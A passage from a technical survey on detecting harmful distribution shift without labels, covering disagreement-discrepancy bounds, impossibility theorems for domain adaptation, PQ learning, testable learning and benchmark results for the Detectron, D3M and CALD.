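In discussing the identity, Nguyen and colleagues note that simple classes can have a high η, so that ξ may be zero and the shift "hence a non-deteriorating shift". This is true by definition. If ξ is zero and g is in H, the witness argument also rules out any loss of accuracy. If g may be outside H, a high η can mean either that every plausible model agrees with f for good reason or that H is too limited to contain a model that disagrees with f.

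An operator can at least tell when η is high. If a domain classifier distinguishes P from Q with accuracy a, TV is at least 2a − 1, and a disagreement detector gives an estimate of ξ. When a is close to 1 and the estimate of ξ is close to 0, η must be large. The operator then has good reason to label a few deployment inputs, because it is impossible to tell from unlabelled inputs which explanation is right.

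The reverse problem is a formally deteriorating shift that does no harm. Lemma A.1 of the D3M paper is meant to address this by giving conditions under which formal deterioration is equivalent to a real loss of accuracy. It assumes that the labelling rule stays fixed and that TV is at most κ. One direction follows from the witness argument, and the other requires a critic whose discrepancy is at least 2(κ + ε).

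No critic can meet this condition. A discrepancy, like a loss of accuracy, is a difference in the probability of a single event, here that h and f differ. It therefore can't exceed TV, which is at most κ, and 2(κ + ε) is greater than κ for any positive κ. If κ is zero, P and Q are identical and there is nothing to detect. The proof uses the bound of κ in an intermediate step and then requires a discrepancy above it. The mistake is still in the latest version of the paper.

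Choosing a lower threshold wouldn't repair the lemma. In a variant of Example B, the predictor f uses the correct feature, x1, and only a share κ of the inputs from Q have opposite signs. TV is then exactly κ, and the critic that uses x2 has a discrepancy of κ, the largest any function could have. But f is still right on every input. So for any amount of shift, the largest possible disagreement can occur without any loss of accuracy, even when the true rule is in H.

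The theory therefore implies that if g is in H and a thorough search finds no discrepancy, accuracy hasn't fallen. An alarm supports only the weaker conclusion that the source data aren't enough to determine whether accuracy has fallen.

### A condition on the critic instead of the class

Requiring H to contain the true rule exactly is a lot to ask. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg need only a critic h′ in H whose discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true rule:

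Δ(g) ≤ Δ(h′)

If H contains g, the best critic meets this condition because g is one of the candidates. The best critic may also meet it when H contains neither g nor anything that resembles g. It can be wrong about every input from Q, as long as it disagrees with f often enough. It can also be inaccurate on P, since the search covers all of H and not only H_p.

Their error bound follows almost at once. By the definition of Δ(g),

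Q(E) = P(E) + Δ(g)

and replacing Δ(g) with something at least as large gives

Q(E) ≤ P(E) + Δ(h′)

Everything on the right-hand side can be estimated from labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. The remaining step allows for sampling error. Write the right-hand side as P(f ≠ g) + Q(h′ ≠ f) − P(h′ ≠ f) and estimate it from n source examples and m deployment inputs. Each source example contributes 1/n, 0 or −1/n to the estimate, and each deployment input contributes 1/m or 0. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent, bounded terms is likely to stray from its expected value. It shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for the estimated quantities after adding a margin of

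√[(n + 4m) · ln(1/δ) / (2nm)]

This requires data not used to train the critic, so Rosenfeld and Garg set some aside. With 10,000 source examples, 5,000 deployment inputs and a 1 per cent risk of error, the margin is 3.7 percentage points. With only 50 deployment inputs it is 21.7 points, so the bound isn't much use to a hospital that wants an answer after a few dozen patients.

The condition is also equivalent to the bound, apart from the sampling margin, because subtracting the exact equation for Q(E) from the bound leaves Δ(g) ≤ Δ(h′). So an operator who wants to know whether to trust the bound on a new hospital's data is not helped by hearing that it holds if the condition does.

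Rosenfeld and Garg point out this equivalence and use it to check the condition. If labels from Q become available later and the error rate is far enough below the bound, the condition almost certainly held. With the richest critics they tried, they could confirm the condition for 55.7 per cent of the benchmark shifts that had at least 500 deployment inputs, at a one-in-a-million risk of error per shift. The check was inconclusive for the rest. Because it needs labels from Q, it can only support the condition for past shifts.

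The table applies the condition to the earlier examples, with values in percentage points. In each case f makes no errors on P, so the largest discrepancy in H is also the upper limit on f's error rate on Q, before adding any sampling margin.

| Example and class H | True loss, Δ(g) | Largest Δ in H_p, which is ξ | Largest Δ in H | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, thresholds | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| A with the benign Q, thresholds | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
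| B, thresholds on one feature | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| C, trees of depth 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The condition holds in the first three rows and fails in the last. In the second row, the larger search makes the limit 50 points too high, though it is still valid. An upper limit on error can reassure an operator when it is low, but a high limit isn't evidence that anything has gone wrong.

Restricting H can only lower the largest discrepancy, and with it the limit. The result then looks more reassuring, although f is no better. At some point the limit falls below the true error rate, and an operator without labels cannot directly tell when.

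### Reasons to believe the condition

The theorem can't justify the condition, so it needs other support. One argument is that nobody chose the true labels to contradict f. Rosenfeld and Garg also appeal to simplicity. If every reasonably simple rule that fits the source labels implies that f does well on Q, they consider it more likely that f does well there than that the true rule is very complex.

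This is a sensible way to bet across many shifts, but how simple a rule looks depends on the class. The true rule in Example C uses only three yes-or-no questions, which few people would call very complex, yet that is one question too many for trees of depth 2. The argument is much stronger for a class that includes most of the rules people would consider plausible.

The condition can be expected to fail in advance when f is trained with a domain-adversarial method. These methods deliberately learn features that make P and Q hard to tell apart, in the hope that f will then work on both. But one way to tell P and Q apart is to guess "Q" whenever h′ and f differ and "P" otherwise, which has accuracy ½(1 + Δ(h′)). If no rule based on the features does much better than chance, no critic based on them can have a large discrepancy. The upper limit will then be low whether or not f is accurate on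 Q, and Rosenfeld and Garg warn against relying on it in this case.

#### Finding the best critic

A class that contains a suitable critic helps only if training finds that critic. Disagreement either happens or doesn't, so it provides no useful gradient for training, and researchers replace it with a smooth loss. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* proves that the losses used by Rosenfeld and Garg and by the Detectron can lead to the wrong critic, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the class.

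Suppose there are ten possible labels, and let p and q be the densities of P and Q at a single input. To maximise the discrepancy, a critic should contradict f there whenever q exceeds p. Minimising Rosenfeld and Garg's loss gives a critic that contradicts f only when q exceeds 1.8p. With the Detectron's loss, if P and Q have equal weight, q has to exceed 9p. That loss is lowest on inputs from Q when the critic splits the probability it doesn't give to f's label evenly among the other nine. Each gets only a ninth of it, so f's label can still be the most probable. With two labels, both thresholds reduce to q > p.

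This underestimates the largest discrepancy where P and Q overlap, which makes the upper limit too low. The same paper proposes a loss that provably avoids this when the search is over all functions, but the corresponding guarantee for a restricted class remains an open problem for deep networks. The new loss therefore removes one source of missed disagreement but does not remove the restriction to H.

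Mishra and Liu see a different problem in the overlap, where the critic has to agree with f on inputs from P and contradict it on very similar inputs from Q. This makes training unstable and, in their view, produces critics that disagree more than necessary. They use a domain classifier to find the overlap and give disagreement there little weight. Their version of the bound therefore needs the extra assumption that f's errors in the overlap contribute no more to its error rate on Q than to its error rate on P.

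The reasoning is that f had plenty of training examples there and should have learned them well. In randomly generated data, the two contributions were nearly equal. But this reasoning fails if a shift sends more inputs to a region where f was already weak. In the example with the cut at 0.2, the inputs between 0.1 and 0.2 make up 5 per cent of P and 15 per cent of Q, and f gets all of them wrong. Discounting disagreement there would hide the whole loss of accuracy. This kind of loss is the easiest to estimate without new labels, because the operator can use the source data to find where f fails and then only has to count how many new inputs land there.

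## Limits on what any test without labels can guarantee

The guarantees for disagreement detectors depend on facts about the true rule g that unlabelled inputs can't confirm, such as whether g belongs to H. Learning theorists studying domain adaptation, the problem of using labelled data from P to predict well on Q, have shown that no test without labels can avoid such assumptions in general. Their results also show fairly precisely what an operator has to assume.

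### A bound with a term that needs labels

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every predictor f in H satisfies

Q(E) ≤ P(E) + D + λ

D is half of a quantity that they call the HΔH-divergence. It is the largest change between P and Q in how often two models from H disagree with each other:

D = max |Q(h ≠ h′) − P(h ≠ h′)|, over all h and h′ in H

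As before, λ is the smallest sum of error rates on P and Q that any single model in H achieves. For the proof, let h* be the model that achieves λ.

1. Wherever f is wrong on Q, either h* is wrong too or f and h* differ. So Q(E) ≤ Q(h* ≠ g) + Q(f ≠ h*).
2. By the definition of D, Q(f ≠ h*) ≤ P(f ≠ h*) + D.
3. On P, f and h* can differ only where one of them is wrong. So P(f ≠ h*) ≤ P(E) + P(h* ≠ g).
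4. Put the three together. The two error rates of h* add up to λ, which gives the bound.

An operator can estimate D from unlabelled inputs, because it depends only on how often models in H disagree, and the estimate converges if H has a finite VC dimension. In Example A, D is 1 because two classifiers that predict 1 above thresholds of 1 and 3 agree on all of P and differ on all of Q. Since λ is 1/2 and f makes no errors on P, the upper bound on f's error rate on Q is 150 per cent, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent.

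No threshold has a smaller combined error than f, so we can take h* to be f. Then f and h* never differ, so f's whole 50 per cent error rate appears in step 1 as Q(h* ≠ g), which is part of λ. D is large only because P and Q don't overlap, and it is just as large for the benign Q from 1 to 2, where λ is 0.

So the loss lies entirely in λ, the term that an operator can't calculate. Suppose instead that crops tolerated any amount of water, so that the true label was 1 for every input from 0 upward. The labels on P and the unlabelled inputs from Q would be the same as before, but λ would be 0 instead of 1/2. Any formula that uses only the available data would give the same value for λ in both cases, so it would be wrong in at least one.

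D detects some shifts that a disagreement detector misses, because neither model in the pair has to be accurate on P. In Example C, the rules "x2 is positive" and "x3 is positive" agree on all of P and differ on all of Q, so D is 1 even for single thresholds. But a third switch hides the shift again. Suppose the product of x2, x3 and x4 is always positive on P and always negative on Q, and the true label matches f's prediction on P and is the opposite on Q. Any two of the features have the same joint distribution on P as on Q, so no pair of single thresholds changes its rate of disagreement. D is therefore 0 and λ is 1. Since f is wrong on every input from Q, the bound is exact, and λ accounts for all of it.

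### Classifiers that may abstain

A method could decline to classify inputs where there is reason to doubt its prediction, instead of giving one verdict on the whole batch. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea as PQ learning, the theory behind the Detectron. The learner receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and returns a predictor and the set of inputs it will classify. It succeeds if the share of P that it rejects is small and the share of Q that it both accepts and misclassifies is also small.

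The definition doesn't limit how much of Q the learner may reject, because rejecting everything may be the only safe course when Q lies entirely outside the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the rejection rate on Q is at most the rejection rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. This bound provides no limit when P and Q don't overlap.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works in rounds on n source examples and n deployment inputs:

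1. Train f on the source examples, choosing the model in H with the fewest errors.
2. Search H for the critic with the highest score. The score is the share of deployment inputs, among those not yet rejected, on which the critic contradicts f, minus n + 1 times the share of source inputs on which it contradicts f.
3. If the score is at most ε, stop and accept everything not yet rejected.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which critic and f differ, including future ones, and return to step 2.

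Because of the heavy penalty, a critic that disagrees with f on even one source input scores below zero. The search needs only an ordinary training algorithm, run on n + 1 copies of each source example with f's label and one copy of each remaining deployment input with the opposite of f's label. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

If g belongs to H, Rejectron keeps both quantities small for any P and Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, it rejects at most ε* of P and makes errors on at most 2ε* of Q, where

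ε* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

and d is the VC dimension of H. For the thresholds of Example A, d is 2. With 10,000 inputs of each sort and a 1 per cent risk of failure, the limits are 13 per cent of P rejected and 26 per cent of Q misclassified. With a million of each they are 1.5 and 3.1 per cent. Much faster progress is impossible in general, since Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes any PQ learner's errors and rejections add up to at least the order of √(d/n).

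The proof again uses g as a witness. When g is the critic, its score equals the share of the batch that f would still get wrong, so Rejectron can't stop while that share exceeds ε.

In Example A with thresholds, there is no such witness, so Rejectron stops in the first round, accepts everything and misclassifies half of it. With all intervals as critics, it rejects all of Q, but it also rejects all of the benign Q. Rejecting all of the benign Q is a complete success under the definition of PQ learning, because rejections count against the learner only on P.

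#### What remains when g is outside the class

Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a milder form of misspecification. Suppose some model in H has an error rate of at most η on both P and Q, and the learner knows η. They prove that no learner can then guarantee that the error rate on Q and the rejection rate on P are both below √(η/8), and that Rejectron, with a lower penalty, comes close to this limit. When η is low, the limit can be several times η. It is about 3.5 per cent when η is 1 per cent, and about 8 per cent when η is 5 per cent. In Example A, the smallest possible η is 50 per cent. More importantly, η depends on labels from Q, just as λ does, so the operator has to guess it.

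Random label noise does less damage than the lack of a rule that fits the labels. Rejectron still works if each label is flipped with a probability below some limit under one half and there is enough additional source data.

A variant called URejectron ignores the labels and, much like D, looks for pairs of models in H that agree on the source inputs and differ on the new ones. It would reject all of Q in Example A with thresholds as H, and in Example C with single-feature thresholds as H. It would also reject the benign Q, and it would accept everything in the version with three switches. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a guarantee for it, but again only for rules g in the class.

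An experiment with URejectron makes a good case for examining the deployment inputs. The training data were images of eight lower-case handwritten letters, and half of the test batch consisted of barely altered copies of a few letters that a classifier had got wrong. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns what to reject from source data alone, had an error rate of 77 per cent on this batch. The simplest form of URejectron, which here amounts to a domain classifier with an adjustable cutoff, achieved low error while rejecting few source images.

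### Tests that certify a predictor

Both D and Rejectron can be very slow to compute. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, note that all known methods of calculating divergences like D take exponential time, even for linear classifiers. They propose a different arrangement, in which the learner runs a fast test on the new inputs and either rejects the whole batch or accepts it and returns a predictor. The learner must meet two requirements with high probability:

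- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the predictor's error rate on Q is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if Q is identical to P, it accepts.

Acceptance therefore certifies accuracy, a stronger guarantee than most monitors offer. Rejection establishes very little, because a learner may reject every benign shift and still satisfy the definition. Some published tests accept more shifts than the definition requires. One accepts any Q in a broad family of bell-like distributions, regardless of which member of the family P was.

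The main technique compares moments, which are averages of products of up to k features. The learner computes these moments on P and on Q, and rejects if any of them differ noticeably between the two. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the source labels and predicts with its sign. This works if each rule in H lies between two polynomials of degree k that are close together on P. The squared difference of two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, polynomials that are close on P are also close on Q, so the fitted polynomial also predicts well on Q. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) credits this pairing of moment checks and polynomial fitting with much of the recent progress in testable learning.

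The table lists some of the classes that Klivans and colleagues cover. In it, d is the number of features, and the exponents omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Class | Source distribution | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rules through the origin | Standardised and log-concave, for example Gaussian | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All linear rules, with g in the class | Gaussian | Time d^(log 1/ε) |
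| All linear rules, with g possibly outside | Gaussian, or uniform on features of ±1 | Time d^(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform on features of ±1 | Time d^(log(s/ε)) |
| Convex regions | Gaussian | At least 2^(0.04d) examples |
| Monotone rules | Uniform on features of ±1 | At least 2^(0.04d) examples |

A monotone rule never switches its answer from 1 to 0 when a feature increases. The last two rows give proofs of difficulty that hold for ε up to 0.1 and large d, even when g is in the class. With 1,000 features, 2^(0.04d) is about a trillion. Both classes are much easier to learn when there is no shift to test for.

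The tests assume nothing about Q, but they do assume that P has a convenient form, such as a Gaussian, which hospital records do not follow. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that without this assumption, rejecting whole batches is computationally equivalent to PQ learning. One direction of the proof builds a PQ learner from a batch learner. When the batch learner rejects, it has distinguished P from Q at least slightly, and repeating this on smaller and smaller regions separates the inputs to refuse from those the PQ learner can safely classify. PQ learning of linear rules is at least as hard as a well-known problem for which nobody had an efficient algorithm, so the same is true of these tests without the assumption on P.

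They also found a way around this difficulty for linear rules. An efficient algorithm exists for any P and Q if, before receiving any data from Q, the learner can obtain labels for source inputs of its choice. This is realistic in some fields, where an expert can label selected old cases without time pressure. The algorithm still assumes that the true rule is linear.

#### How λ returns

The guarantee is weaker when H may not contain g. For the moment-matching method, Klivans and colleagues prove that the error rate is at most 32λ + ε when the test accepts, which is uninformative once λ reaches about 3 per cent. Later work reduced this bound to λ + opt + ε, where opt is the smallest error rate on P of any model in H.

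The newest result removes opt. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, defines the shift multiaccuracy error of a predictor f as the largest value, over all models c in H, of

Q(f ≠ c) − P(c ≠ g)

If this is small, then f disagrees with each model on Q hardly more often than that model is wrong on P. Everything in the formula is available without labels from Q. Applying it to the model that achieves λ gives

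Q(E) ≤ shift multiaccuracy error + λ

so a learner that accepts only when the first term is at most ε has an error rate of at most λ + ε. The price is that the predictor may have to choose some of its answers at random.

This is an improvement, but it doesn't help with the earlier examples. If f makes no errors on P, then P(c ≠ g) equals P(c ≠ f), and the shift multiaccuracy error is the largest disagreement discrepancy in H. This discrepancy is zero in Example C with trees of depth 2, so the learner may accept f. The certificate then guarantees an error rate of at most λ + ε, which is vacuous because λ is 1.

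Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. They keep the inputs the same and reverse every label on Q. The learner has to accept because the inputs haven't changed, and its predictor is then wrong almost everywhere. They admit that this case is contrived. It also isn't covariate shift, because the labelling rule has changed, so it doesn't show that λ is needed when the rule stays fixed.

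### Two labelling rules that fit the same data

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, had already shown that it doesn't. They place inputs on a fine grid between 0 and 1, numbered in order. P is uniform on the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and Q is uniform on the even-numbered ones. H contains thresholds. Two thresholds differ only on a run of neighbouring points, and any such run holds nearly equal shares of P and Q, so D is close to zero.

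The true rule could also label all the even points 0, or it could label them all 1. Each rule is fixed, so both cases are covariate shift. A predictor that always answers 0 is perfect on P in both cases, but on Q it is perfect under the first rule and always wrong under the second. A learner receives the same data in both cases, so whatever predictor it returns, the error rates on Q under the two rules add up to 100 per cent. Under at least one rule, the error rate is therefore at least 50 per cent.

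The theorem extends this to any class with a finite VC dimension on an infinite set of inputs, and to samples of any size. Covariate shift and a small D are therefore not enough for successful adaptation. A companion theorem proves the same for covariate shift and a small λ, using a Q concentrated on a small part of the source range. That part has so little probability under P that some threshold classifies both distributions well, whichever label the new inputs have. Only a small D and a small λ together are enough, and the assumption of covariate shift is then unnecessary.

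Giving more weight to source examples that resemble Q is a popular fix, but it does no better in the worst case. Ben-David and colleagues describe two learning problems that have the same source data and the same unlabelled inputs from Q. Reweighting reduces the error rate on Q from 100 per cent to almost zero in one problem, but raises it from zero to almost 100 per cent in the other.

These theorems are about learners, but the same argument applies to alarms. Any detector's chance of raising an alarm depends only on the data it receives. If two rules fit those data equally well, and the shift is harmful under one and benign under the other, the detector must raise the alarm equally often in both cases, so its power against the harmful shift equals its false alarm rate on the benign one. This holds for any statistic, class or training method, though in the grid example a single label from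 Q would be enough to tell the two rules apart.

Ben-David and colleagues agree that adaptation clearly works in practice, but the argument doesn't depend on implausible labels, such as ones that alternate along a grid. In Example A it works just as well with two ordinary beliefs about crops, that too much water harms them and that it doesn't.

Assuming that the true rule is simple does not always help either. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, consider problems in which a small class contains the true rule for Q, and add strong assumptions about how P and Q are related. The total number of examples needed still grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some of these settings, however, most of the examples can be unlabelled inputs from Q, which are usually easy to collect.

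### If every function is allowed

An operator worried about λ could add models to H. This can only reduce λ, which is zero if H contains every function, because g is then in H. But it can also only increase the disagreement that the bound has to allow for. The table shows this for the harmful Q of Example A, where f's error rate is 50 per cent. It uses the sharper form of the bound, which replaces D with the largest disagreement discrepancy between f and a model in H. Values are in percentage points.

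| Class H | Largest discrepancy | λ | Upper limit on f's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Intervals at least 2 long | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| All intervals | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All functions | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Without labels, an operator can see only the second column, which is the same for the first two classes. An operator who used thresholds and assumed λ was zero would get the right limit by luck.

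When H contains every function, D becomes TV, because every event is the set where some two functions differ. A critic can then reverse f's answers outside the source range without losing accuracy on P. So any shift onto unseen inputs counts as possibly harmful, whether the new inputs are images with black corners or scans of a disease absent from the training data. In one sense this is correct, since the source data alone can't rule out harm in either case. But the detector then flags benign shifts as readily as a domain classifier does.

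Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate total variation distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. If the inputs are continuous measurements, hardly any new input exactly repeats an old one, even when nothing has changed. An unrestricted critic could therefore contradict f on an entire batch from P as easily as on one from Q, and the detector would never raise an alarm. Stavropoulos's analysis suggests a similar problem for less restricted classes that still have some limits. His kind of learner needs more examples whenever H is enlarged in a way that raises its Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the class can fit random labels.

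We therefore need some assumption about the true rule that comes from outside the data. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues want such assumptions to be precise, strong enough to support a guarantee, and possible for an expert in the field to judge. They think very few assumptions in use meet all three conditions. "λ is small" is precise, but a doctor would struggle to say whether it holds for a class of neural networks. The agronomist's knowledge of how much water crops tolerate, which would settle Example A, comes closer to meeting the conditions.

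## Benchmark tests of disagreement detectors

Once a detector is in use, nobody can check whether its silence is justified. Researchers can check this on benchmark data, because they already have labels for the shifted inputs and can hide them from the detector. Tests of disagreement detectors keep returning to three datasets:

- CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, such as dogs and aeroplanes. P is the original collection, and Q is CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 images that other researchers later gathered in a very similar way.
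- Camelyon17 contains images of lymph node tissue, and the task is to recognise cancer. P comes from three hospitals and Q from another hospital, whose images have more contrast.
- The UCI heart disease records came up earlier, with P from Cleveland and Hungary and Q from Switzerland and Long Beach.

All three shifts are harmful. Ginsberg and colleagues trained predictors whose accuracy fell from 87 to 77 per cent on the photographs and from 93 to 81 per cent on the tissue images. On the heart disease records, the AUC of their boosted decision trees fell from 0.88 to 0.70.

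### The Detectron

With two labels, a critic can learn to contradict the predictor by training on the opposite label. With ten labels there are nine ways to disagree, and the Detectron doesn't favour any of them. Its disagreement loss for one input is

−[1 / (N − 1)] · Σ ln p(c), summed over every label c except the predictor's

where N is the number of labels and p(c) is the probability that the critic gives to label c. The loss is smallest when the critic gives the predictor's label no probability and divides everything equally among the others. A simpler loss would just reward the critic for lowering the probability of the predictor's label, but on the usual logarithmic scale that reward has no limit, which makes training unstable.

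With many labels, a critic can get close to the lowest possible value of this loss while still agreeing with the predictor. For ten labels, the lowest possible loss is about 2.20, and a critic that narrowly agrees with the predictor can reach about 2.30. For two labels, the corresponding losses are 0 and 0.69, a much wider gap.

The critic also has to stay accurate on the source data. Rejectron, the PQ learning algorithm, ensures this by making n + 1 copies of each of its n source examples, which is impractical for a large dataset. Ginsberg and colleagues instead multiply the disagreement loss by 1/(|Q| + 1), where |Q| is the number of inputs in the batch. For a batch of 50, the weight is 1/51, so if each success counted as one point, contradicting the predictor on every input would earn 50/51 of a point, slightly less than getting one more source example right. This is only a rule of thumb,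 because training minimises a smooth loss and doesn't count successes, so they also stop training if the critic's accuracy on held-out source data drops by more than 5 per cent.

One critic may miss some inputs where disagreement is possible, so the Detectron trains up to five. Each new critic is trained to disagree with f only on the inputs where all earlier critics agreed with it, and the disagreement rate is the share of the batch on which at least one critic disagrees with f. But extra critics don't help if the class contains no suitable critic, as in Example A, where every permitted threshold agrees with f on all of Q.

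The Detectron measures disagreement on the same deployment inputs that its critics trained on, because using fresh ones would mean splitting an already small batch. This inflates the disagreement rate, but it also inflates the rate in the rehearsals on source data. Ginsberg and colleagues ran 100 rehearsals with source inputs kept out of training, and set the threshold so that 5 per cent of the rehearsals exceeded it.

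The tests also included a version based on entropy, which measures how evenly the averaged probabilities of the predictor and its critics are spread over the labels. This version can respond when the critics' confidence falls but their predicted labels stay the same.

The table gives the power of both versions and four rivals with 10, 20 and 50 deployment inputs, at a 5 per cent false alarm rate. Each figure comes from 100 random batches and has a standard error of at most 0.05. The ordinary ensembles are sets of networks that differ only in their random starting points and are not trained to disagree. The deep-kernel test compares the inputs directly, using a neural network to learn which differences to look for.

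| Detector | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 0.37, 0.54, 0.83 | 0.97, 1.00, 0.96 | 0.24, 0.57, 0.82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 0.35, 0.56, 0.92 | 0.97, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.45, 0.88, 1.00 |
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 0.23, 0.40, 0.74 | 0.10, 0.11, 0.13 | 0.02, 0.00, 0.32 |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 0.33, 0.52, 0.68 | 0.14, 0.26, 0.82 | 0.13, 0.32, 0.64 |
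| Domain classifier | 0.03, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.11, 0.59, 0.59 | 0.15, 0.51, 0.98 |
| Deep-kernel test | 0.24, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.42, 0.62, 0.69 | 0.09, 0.12, 0.27 |

The Detectron's advantage was largest on the tissue images. With only ten images, it had a power of 0.97, compared with 0.42 for the next best method, the deep-kernel test, and at most 0.16 for the others. The 0.42 may be unreliable, because the deep-kernel test's power on the photographs fell from 0.24 to 0.05 as the batches grew, when power should rise with more data.

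The comparison with ordinary ensembles is the most informative about model classes because both methods use the same kind of network on the images. With 50 tissue images, counting disagreements in an ordinary ensemble gave a power of 0.13, while the Detectron's disagreement version reached 0.96. So the class contained models that were accurate on P and contradicted the predictor on the new hospital's images, but normal training rarely produced them. On the photographs, the ordinary ensemble did nearly as well as the Detectron's deliberate search for disagreement, with a power of 0.74 against 0.83.

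The domain classifier did no better than chance on the photographs. But it has to train on half of the batch, so it had at most 25 new images to learn from, and this result is weak evidence about whether its model class was adequate. It did much better on the heart disease records, where both it and the Detectron used boosted trees. With 50 patients, its power was 0.98, compared with 0.82 for the Detectron's disagreement version and 1.00 for the entropy version.

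Ginsberg and colleagues also tried Projection Norm, a method that estimates a model's error rate from unlabelled inputs, as a shift detector on the photographs. With 50 images it had a power of 0.39, and it needed about 500 to detect the shift almost every time.

All these figures measure how often a detector flagged a shift, and every shift was harmful. A detector that flagged any change would get a perfect score, so the table can't show whether the Detectron also flags benign shifts. A smaller experiment on the photographs is better evidence that it responds to errors. Ginsberg and colleagues trained up to ten critics in turn and removed the images on which any critic disagreed with the predictor. The predictor's accuracy on the remaining images rose as they added critics, so the critics tended to disagree with the predictor where it was wrong.

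In another test, the Detectron quickly raised the alarm when a model trained on pictures of light-skinned celebrities was given pictures of other people. This result is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't report whether the model made more mistakes on those pictures. The paper does warn that such alarms could keep a hospital from using a model and leave the hospital's patients with worse care.

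### D3M

The Detectron needs the source data and several rounds of training every time a new batch arrives. This is slow for a large network, and privacy rules may forbid a hospital from keeping the training records next to the deployed model. D3M does all its training in advance. Its predictor is a neural network with a Bayesian last layer, which gives each label a range of plausible scores instead of a single score. The procedure of Nguyen and colleagues is:

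1. Take the label with the highest average probability as the predictor's answer for each input.
2. For each input in the batch, draw random scores from the last layer, turn them into probabilities, and draw a label at random according to those probabilities.
3. Repeat step 2 to get 5,000 sets of answers for the batch, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the predictor.
4. Do the same in advance for 1,000 batches of held-out source inputs, and raise the alarm if the new batch exceeds, say, 90 per cent of them.

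The sampled models differ only in the last layer, so the detector searched a much narrower class than the whole network could express. Nguyen and colleagues report that these models mostly agreed with the predictor, which is why step 2 does not use the label with the highest score, although that would be the more natural choice.

Their fix is to draw the labels at random and divide the scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities more evenly. They used a temperature of 2 for the tissue images. For the photographs and the heart disease records they used 1, which leaves the scores unchanged.

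Random labels increase disagreement, which is different from finding a critic. At a temperature of 1, the chance that a sampled label differs from the predictor's answer is exactly one minus the predictor's confidence in that answer, because both come from averaging over the same random scores. D3M also draws the scores separately for each input, so apart from sampling noise, the alarm depends only on how confident the predictor is about the inputs in the batch.

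This doesn't help when the model class is too simple. In Example A, a model with a single cut would normally be more confident on Q than on P, because Q lies further from the cut, so D3M would not flag the shift either.

The table gives D3M's average power over ten separately trained models, with the standard deviation between models.

| Inputs in the batch | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
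|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 ± 0.10 | 0.89 ± 0.20 | 0.38 ± 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.45 ± 0.10 | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 0.25 ± 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.69 ± 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.93 ± 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |

On the tissue images, D3M is nearly as good as the Detectron and needs only a fraction of the computation during deployment. On the heart disease records, the spread is a serious problem because an operator trains one model rather than ten, and with batches of 50 that model's detector might nearly always work or usually fail. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this shortcoming and leave the batch size to the operator. Batches of 200 largely solve the problem, if the operator can wait for that many patients.

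The comparison with other detectors favours D3M more than it appears to. Nguyen and colleagues ran D3M at a 10 per cent false alarm rate, but their figures for the other detectors are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues also counted only trained models whose false alarm rate on fresh source data was below 10 per cent, and chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the shifts in the test. An operator could repeat the false alarm check, which needs only source data, but couldn't choose settings by how well they detect a shift that hasn't happened yet.

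### CALD

For some newer predictors, such as prior-fitted networks (PFNs), training another model of the same kind isn't practical. A PFN is a large model trained once on millions of artificial tables. Given a table of labelled examples and some new rows, it predicts labels for the new rows without further training. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen and colleagues propose a detector for PFNs called CALD and test it on TabPFN and TabICL.

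A PFN converts each row into internal features, and a small final part, the decoder, converts those features into label probabilities. CALD trains only the decoder. Over 50 steps, it trains the decoder to classify some labelled source inputs, called anchors, correctly and to contradict its original predictions on the batch being tested. The second objective uses the Detectron's disagreement loss, but with full weight.

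CALD then raises the alarm based on the loss on the anchors, not the disagreement on the batch. The alarm is raised if this loss is lower than about 95 per cent of the losses from 50 rehearsals with source batches. If the batch resembles the anchors, the decoder can't contradict its own predictions on the batch without making worse predictions on the anchors, so the anchor loss stays high. If the batch differs from the anchors, the decoder can do both, and the anchor loss falls.

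#### The theory and its failed condition

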